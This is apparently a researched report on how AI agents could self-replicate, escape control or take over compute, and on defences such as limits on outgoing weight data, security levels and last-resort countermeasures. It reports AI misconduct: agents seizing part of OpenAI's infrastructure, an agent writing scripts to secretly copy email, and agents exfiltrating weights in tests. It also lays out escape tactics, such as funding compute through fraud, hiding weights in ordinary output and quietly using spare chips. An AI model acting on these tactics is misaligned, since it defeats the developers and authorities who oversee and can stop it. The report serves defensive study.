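This is especially true of the most capable models. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 2.5 terabytes, so it needs at least 32 processors with 80 GB of memory each. That many processors would belong to a company that pays for the electricity and usually knows who is using them. A small model can go unnoticed on much cheaper hardware, but it is worse at adapting. An escaped AI would therefore have to give up some capability to stay hidden, at least until small models improve.

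METR's "rogue replication" threat model, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published in November 2024, describes how an AI might avoid this choice. Its agents earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to get powerful processors instead of depending on hijacked home devices. They spread these processors over many hidden sites so that authorities can't shut them all down at once. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large.

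Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, makes a similar argument in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He says an AI could persuade a cloud company to run it, and then its developer couldn't turn it off. The cloud company still could, but it might not know its customer was an AI, or might see no reason to stop serving a paying customer.

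Funding is still the weakest part of both arguments. Agents have become much better at copying themselves since 2024, but none appears to have publicly shown that it can pay for its own computing over a long period without help. Criminals have shown that online fraud can bring in large sums, but agents would have to collect and spend the money without anyone freezing their accounts.

### The warning of a persistent botnet

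On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

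Amodei had in mind a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* reports that he accepted that the attack harmed nobody, but argued that a similar attack by stronger systems could be catastrophic.

Many security experts doubt the forecast. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the internet runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers and with different operating systems, and that this "diversity is a defense." John Thickstun of Cornell University adds that the agents would need an enormous amount of computing power and that the necessary chips are scarce.

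The history of botnets supports Misra. Conficker was one of the largest ever, and it attacked the most common operating system at a time when a third of machines lacked the fix. Even so, Asghari and colleagues counted infections at the peak equal to about 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country and slightly more than 1% in the worst. They counted only machines online in a given hour, so the true share was higher, but still far from the entire internet.

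More recent botnets have also reached only a small part of the internet. Mirai, which infected cameras and other household devices in 2016, peaked at more than 600,000 devices, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also describes four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026. Together they had infected more than 3 million of the billions of devices connected to the internet.

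But those botnets used methods that people had chosen in advance. An agent that can find a new way into each kind of device, as the Toronto worm did in its test, would be less limited by the diversity of devices. That diversity would still slow it down, because it would have to solve many problems instead of one.

Anthropic's October report on TV boxes was partly a response to the objection about computing power. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) describes the report as an early attempt to explain how an AI could get around the shortage by using cheap devices. The report answers only part of the objection, because even millions of these devices couldn't run many copies of a leading model at a useful speed.

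Some sceptics argue that an escaped AI would have to compete for computing power with companies and governments that have stronger models, more money and legal access to data centres. A language model from 2020 could have made its owner rich in 2011, when nothing else came close, but it couldn't support a business today because competitors use better ones. Similarly, an escaped model that would be formidable without rivals might achieve little if people control stronger models and use some of them to search for it.

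That argument works well against an AI that has to earn money to pay for its computing power, but less well against one that steals it and so doesn't have to outbid anyone. Conficker earned nothing after its makers abandoned it, yet it survived for years alongside better software because nobody cared enough about the infected machines. The argument also assumes that the stronger models stay under human direction, which Amodei doubts. If the escaped model is one of the strongest, defenders lose their main advantage.

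A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 therefore seems unlikely. The "persistent" part of the forecast is much easier to believe, because even a worm with no ability to adapt has outlasted every attempt to remove it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack wouldn't have to affect the whole internet to be a disaster.

Fear of such an attack can also lead people to suspect one where there is none. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority had outages in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact in the tech industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the causes appeared to be a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and that nobody had produced evidence of malicious AI.

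### Options of last resort

If an AI spread around the world and threatened to cause a catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would normally be unthinkable. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

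**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States could try to destroy the computers running the AI by exploding nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics.

Nobody knows how well this would work. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions.

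The collateral damage would be enormous. The pulses could disable power grids even if the computers survived, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack and respond with their own weapons. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it could recover while people were left without the power, computers and telephones they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option.

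**Shutting down the internet.** This would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Method | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have the largest network companies stop directing traffic | Most of the internet would become unreachable | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up other routes |
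| Switch off the main servers that translate web names into numerical addresses | Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American, and most lookups would fail after about a day | An AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points and the most important cables would disrupt most traffic | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain |

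Hospitals, banks, emergency services and industrial plants depend on the internet, so a long shutdown could kill people. It also wouldn't remove any copies of the AI. People would have to remove those separately, without the internet to help them coordinate.

In the growth formula, a shutdown would increase *T*, the time the AI needs to double, but it would also reduce *r*, the rate at which defenders remove copies, because they use the internet to find infected machines and send out repairs. Conficker's sinkholes, for example, would have recorded nothing during a shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile only if it slows the AI much more than it slows the defenders.

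**Other AI systems.** Defenders could release programs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", that spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Or they could build a "hunter/killer" AI that finds copies and deletes them. Both would cause less physical damage than the other options. Defenders could also give a hunter whole data centres to run on, while the AI it was hunting would have to scavenge for computing power.

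But digital vermin would take computing power from people as well as from the AI. A hunter might need as much independence as the AI it was chasing, and its makers could lose control of it too. An off switch would reduce that risk, but the hunted AI might find the switch and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

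Vermeer suggests that governments could have better choices if they agreed on plans before a crisis. They could then coordinate many local measures, such as isolating a network or shutting down a particular data centre, instead of taking one drastic measure for the whole world. The Conficker Working Group is an encouraging example because it got competing companies and organisations in many countries to block the same addresses every day. But it formed about three months after the worm appeared, which would be far too late for an AI population that doubles in days.

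Governments would also have to know what they were dealing with. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. That could take a while. OpenAI, for example, needed nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack to agents running on its own machines.

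Since none of the three options is reliable, Vermeer considers it essential to prevent an AI from spreading in the first place.

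## Keeping model weights from leaving

In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are much larger than ordinary output, a low enough limit makes a theft slow enough for somebody to notice. The limit works the same way whether a criminal, a spy or the model itself is sending the weights out. Stopping them from leaving is also much easier than finding every copy afterwards.

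The limit is one of more than 100 security controls in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed this protection, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that thieves could run a stolen model on their own machines, without the company's monitoring and safeguards.

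### Limiting the rate or the total

Anthropic expects the limit to make a large transfer stand out against the small normal flow, so that security software can block it, and to slow any transfer the software misses. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the controls "preliminary" and says the company wants to lower the limit until weights are very difficult to steal unnoticed, even for an attacker who has taken over much of its systems. To introduce the limit, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving and why.

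A stricter method is to limit the total amount of data that can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. That would be 1% of a 1 TB model. But a service that answers customers will eventually use up any fixed limit, and a limit that resets every month only limits the rate.

Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Sourbut notes that attackers can sometimes get into even these networks with ingenuity or a bit of help.

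### How long a terabyte takes

A model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per parameter. A thief who accepts some loss of quality could shrink it to 250 GB by quantising it to 4 bits per parameter before sending it.

The table also estimates the thief's chance of finishing the transfer before anyone notices. It assumes that defenders take ten days on average to notice, the typical time for companies to detect an intrusion, and are equally likely to notice on any day. The chance is e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the length of the transfer in days.

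| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB | Time for 250 GB | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 91% | 98% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 40% | 79% |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 23 days | 0.01% | 10% |
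| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Limiting outgoing data to 100 megabits per second hardly helps, while a limit of 1 megabit per second stops nearly everyone who tries to send the full file. But at the lower limit, shrinking the file through quantisation raises a thief's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in ten. A developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want.

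Ten days is probably too long for a developer that watches for this kind of transfer. But a thief's transfers may look like normal traffic for longer than average if they stay below the limit. Anthropic's two descriptions of its controls don't include its limit, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

### How much has to get out anyway

The limit can't be lower than the normal output. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents wrote as fast as the instances in the Bun port, together they would write around 12 megabits per second, at about 4.5 bytes per token. If all of that text had to leave the protected area, the limit would also have to allow 1 TB out in about eight days.

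A popular public service has a bigger problem. If it wrote a trillion tokens a day, it would send out 4.5 TB of text, so the weights of a 1 TB model would fit into about five hours of its traffic. Compression helps the thief and the developer at the same time:

days to steal the model = (size of the weights ÷ *w*) ÷ (daily output ÷ *c*),

where *w* is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights and *c* is how many times smaller the developer can make the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that this favours the developer, because text usually compresses better than weights. If text shrinks to a tenth and weights to a quarter, the theft takes 13 hours instead of five. That is an improvement, but not enough to rely on.

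The developer can also have the strongest model send out less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests putting a weaker model between the strongest model and the users. The weaker model writes the full answers and asks the stronger one questions that need only a few bits in reply. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave, or processing results inside the protected area. A strong model could also send out only the plan of an experiment for weaker models elsewhere to carry out. These methods seem better suited to research inside a company than to customers who pay for the strongest model's own words.

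A thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking output, which would not trigger an alarm for unusual traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the output to extend the time a secret theft would take "from minutes and hours to days and years".

### Insiders

The limit covers only the network. An insider may be able to carry the weights out on a 1 TB drive, approve an exception or raise the limit. The developer also has to send its models to the data centres that serve customers, so some route must be open to weights. If five sites hold the same model and each has its own limit, a thief with access to all of them can take a fifth of the weights from each and finish in a fifth of the time.

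Anthropic also requires a second person's approval for access to weights. The employee asking for access has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. According to Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, OpenAI also required two people's approval as of May 2026 and Google DeepMind planned to. He knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

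ASL-3 isn't designed to stop government attackers who target Anthropic specifically, or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An AI agent that does research at an AI developer can resemble a sophisticated insider, since its work may require access to the same systems.

The agents that took administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud system in July 2026 might have been able to change a limit enforced there only in software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it still holds if an attacker gets past every other control undetected.

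### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably stop. RAND's SL3 is a different standard from Anthropic's ASL-3, and the two numbering systems don't correspond. The last row's example comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and the others come from RAND.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
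|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restrict and log access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Limit the output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Make the limit low enough for the model's size that theft would take too long |

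RAND interviewed 32 experts and described 38 ways to steal weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't protect a developer from the others. A limit on outgoing data is unusual because it can slow any theft over the network, however the attacker got in, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

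The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers don't publish their security levels, so it is hard to say where they stand now. The speaker also says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A company that allows this doesn't fully meet even SL2.

Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 safeguards seem close to RAND's SL3. Both aim to stop criminal groups, but SL3 also covers insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. ASL-3's limit on outgoing data is an early version of a measure that RAND lists only at SL4. This comparison covers only goals, and testing would be needed to show whether the safeguards meet them.

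The lower levels may not be enough to contain current AI agents. In AISI's RepliBench tests, agents could already exfiltrate weights from simple security set-ups.

### Who can rent a machine

Stolen weights are of little use without a machine to run them. Renting one usually requires a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity, which models had trouble providing in AISI's tests.

Identity checks would work best against large models. Running a 1 TB model takes at least 13 processors with 80 GB of memory each. High-end processors cost $2.50–4 an hour each in Palisade's experiment, so 13 would cost roughly $24,000 to $38,000 a month, enough for a seller to ask who the customer is. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only one cheaper processor, at $1–2 an hour. To catch it, sellers would have to check everyone who rents even one processor, including students and hobbyists who rent one for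 a weekend.

An identity check also works only if the person who passes it is the one using the machine. An agent could use its owner's account or pay somebody to open one. Sellers would also need to watch for changes in how customers use the machines, which costs more than checking identity and intrudes more on customers' privacy.

### Making targets harder to break into

An AI system that can't rent machines may try to break into some. Palisade's researchers say hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. AI agents could also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

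Even incomplete hardening can slow the spread a lot. In Palisade's simulation, an agent that succeeds in 81% of attempts makes about 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If nine out of ten targets resisted every attack, the success rate would fall to about 8%, and the simulation's formula would give between three and four copies. The benefit would be smaller if agents could recognise strong targets and skip them.

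The machines most worth securing are therefore those that can run a capable model, such as servers with powerful graphics processors. Their owners often have the money and staff to do it. Household devices are harder to secure because many never receive updates. According to 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), the Anthropic researchers who tested small models on TV boxes want people to make systems harder for AI to spread through, but also to prepare for a world in which we can't get rid of replicators.

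### Weights that anyone can download

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warning that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could exfiltrate its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. A limit on outgoing data could stop a closed model from exfiltrating its weights, but it can't contain the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer has already published them.

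RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The decision to release a model is the last chance to control it, and RAND thinks that decision should depend on whether the model's risks justify restricting access. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a list of project ideas for security researchers, says that most of the known leading Chinese models are open-weight and unprotected.

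Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Sending 1 TB of weights out of a data centre at 0.8 megabits per second also takes about four months. So by the time a thief could finish stealing a closed model at that rate, an open-weight model with similar abilities may be available anyway.

Guarding closed models is still useful. Four months can be enough for defenders to use a new closed model to find flaws and fix them. The lag is also an average over general ability, so open models may take longer to catch up on a particular dangerous skill. It could grow if the companies that now publish their weights stop. But as long as the lag stays this short, protecting weights mostly just delays when others get the same abilities.

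### What fits under any limit

Some valuable information is so small that the limit won't keep it from leaving. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can give away some of a developer's research secrets. A competitor or an escaped agent could use them to make other models stronger. RAND's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete secret.

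The text-file agents described in *Personality Self-Replicators* would also fit under any limit, since they have no weights to move.

Agents can also do harm with very little outgoing data. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. If it had, the traffic would have been far too small to reach a limit designed around terabytes.

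### Taking control without leaving

An AI system that needs more computing power may do better to stay in its developer's data centre, which already has its weights and the processors and software to run them. Elsewhere, it would first have to find machines and pay for them. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying might be more likely in a place built to run powerful models.

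His argument is convincing for large models. Moving 1 TB between machines inside a data centre is routine, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't affect it. The extra copies could also be hard to detect. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 chips can run about 50,000 copies of a model with a trillion active parameters. A system that secretly used a thousandth of those chips could run 50 copies, and the data centre's total power and processor use would barely change.

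An AI that stays on its developer's computers has to remain hidden or take over the controls, because the developer can switch all of those computers off. According to Wiblin, METR concluded in a 2026 study of internal deployments at four AI companies that models could start small rogue deployments there but would struggle to keep them hidden.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much agents can take over without moving their weights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, said OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and did not view humans as obstacles. Those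 differences are large, and OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew about them.

To counter this kind of threat, a developer needs to know what is running on every processor and who started it. It also needs a way to stop agents that the agents themselves can't disable. A limit on outgoing data still makes it harder for a system that has taken control inside to send its weights out before people switch it off.

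### Self-replication in company policies

AI companies' safety policies list abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed autonomous replication as one of them. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reduced it to a "checkpoint" by late 2024, so reaching it no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The February 2026 version of the policy dropped it as a threshold.

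OpenAI's April 2025 framework made autonomous replication a research category, which covers abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for full tracking. To meet those criteria, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added others for models that might be able to undermine human control through deception.

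The case for these changes is reasonable. Copying by itself does no harm, and small models that pose little danger can already copy themselves in easy tests, so a simple replication threshold would require expensive safeguards for these models. The harm depends on what the copies can do, which thresholds for hacking or AI research may measure better. A closed model also has to get its weights out before it can copy itself elsewhere.

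Some of OpenAI's own criteria count against its choice, though. AISI and Palisade have shown that replication is measurable, at least in test environments. And a copy that nobody can find or switch off would be very difficult to remedy. The stronger objections to tracking replication are that nobody has yet shown that agents can keep themselves running outside a laboratory, and that it is unclear how much damage they would do if they could.

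Live in the Future is more suspicious of the companies' motives. It says they relaxed their rules as measured replication ability rose from 6% to 81%, and points out that the skills needed for replication also make a model useful to paying programmers. The commercial incentive is real, but the dates don't fit the accusation well. Anthropic's first downgrade and OpenAI's change both came before May 2025, when Anthropic released the model that scored 6%. Only Anthropic's final step, in February 2026, came while the ability was rising quickly, and that was three months before Palisade published its results.

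Under the article's proposal, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, developers would publish the results of replication tests for every model above a certain size, and independent testers would verify them. Outsiders could then follow how the ability to replicate develops, even if it no longer triggers any safeguards.
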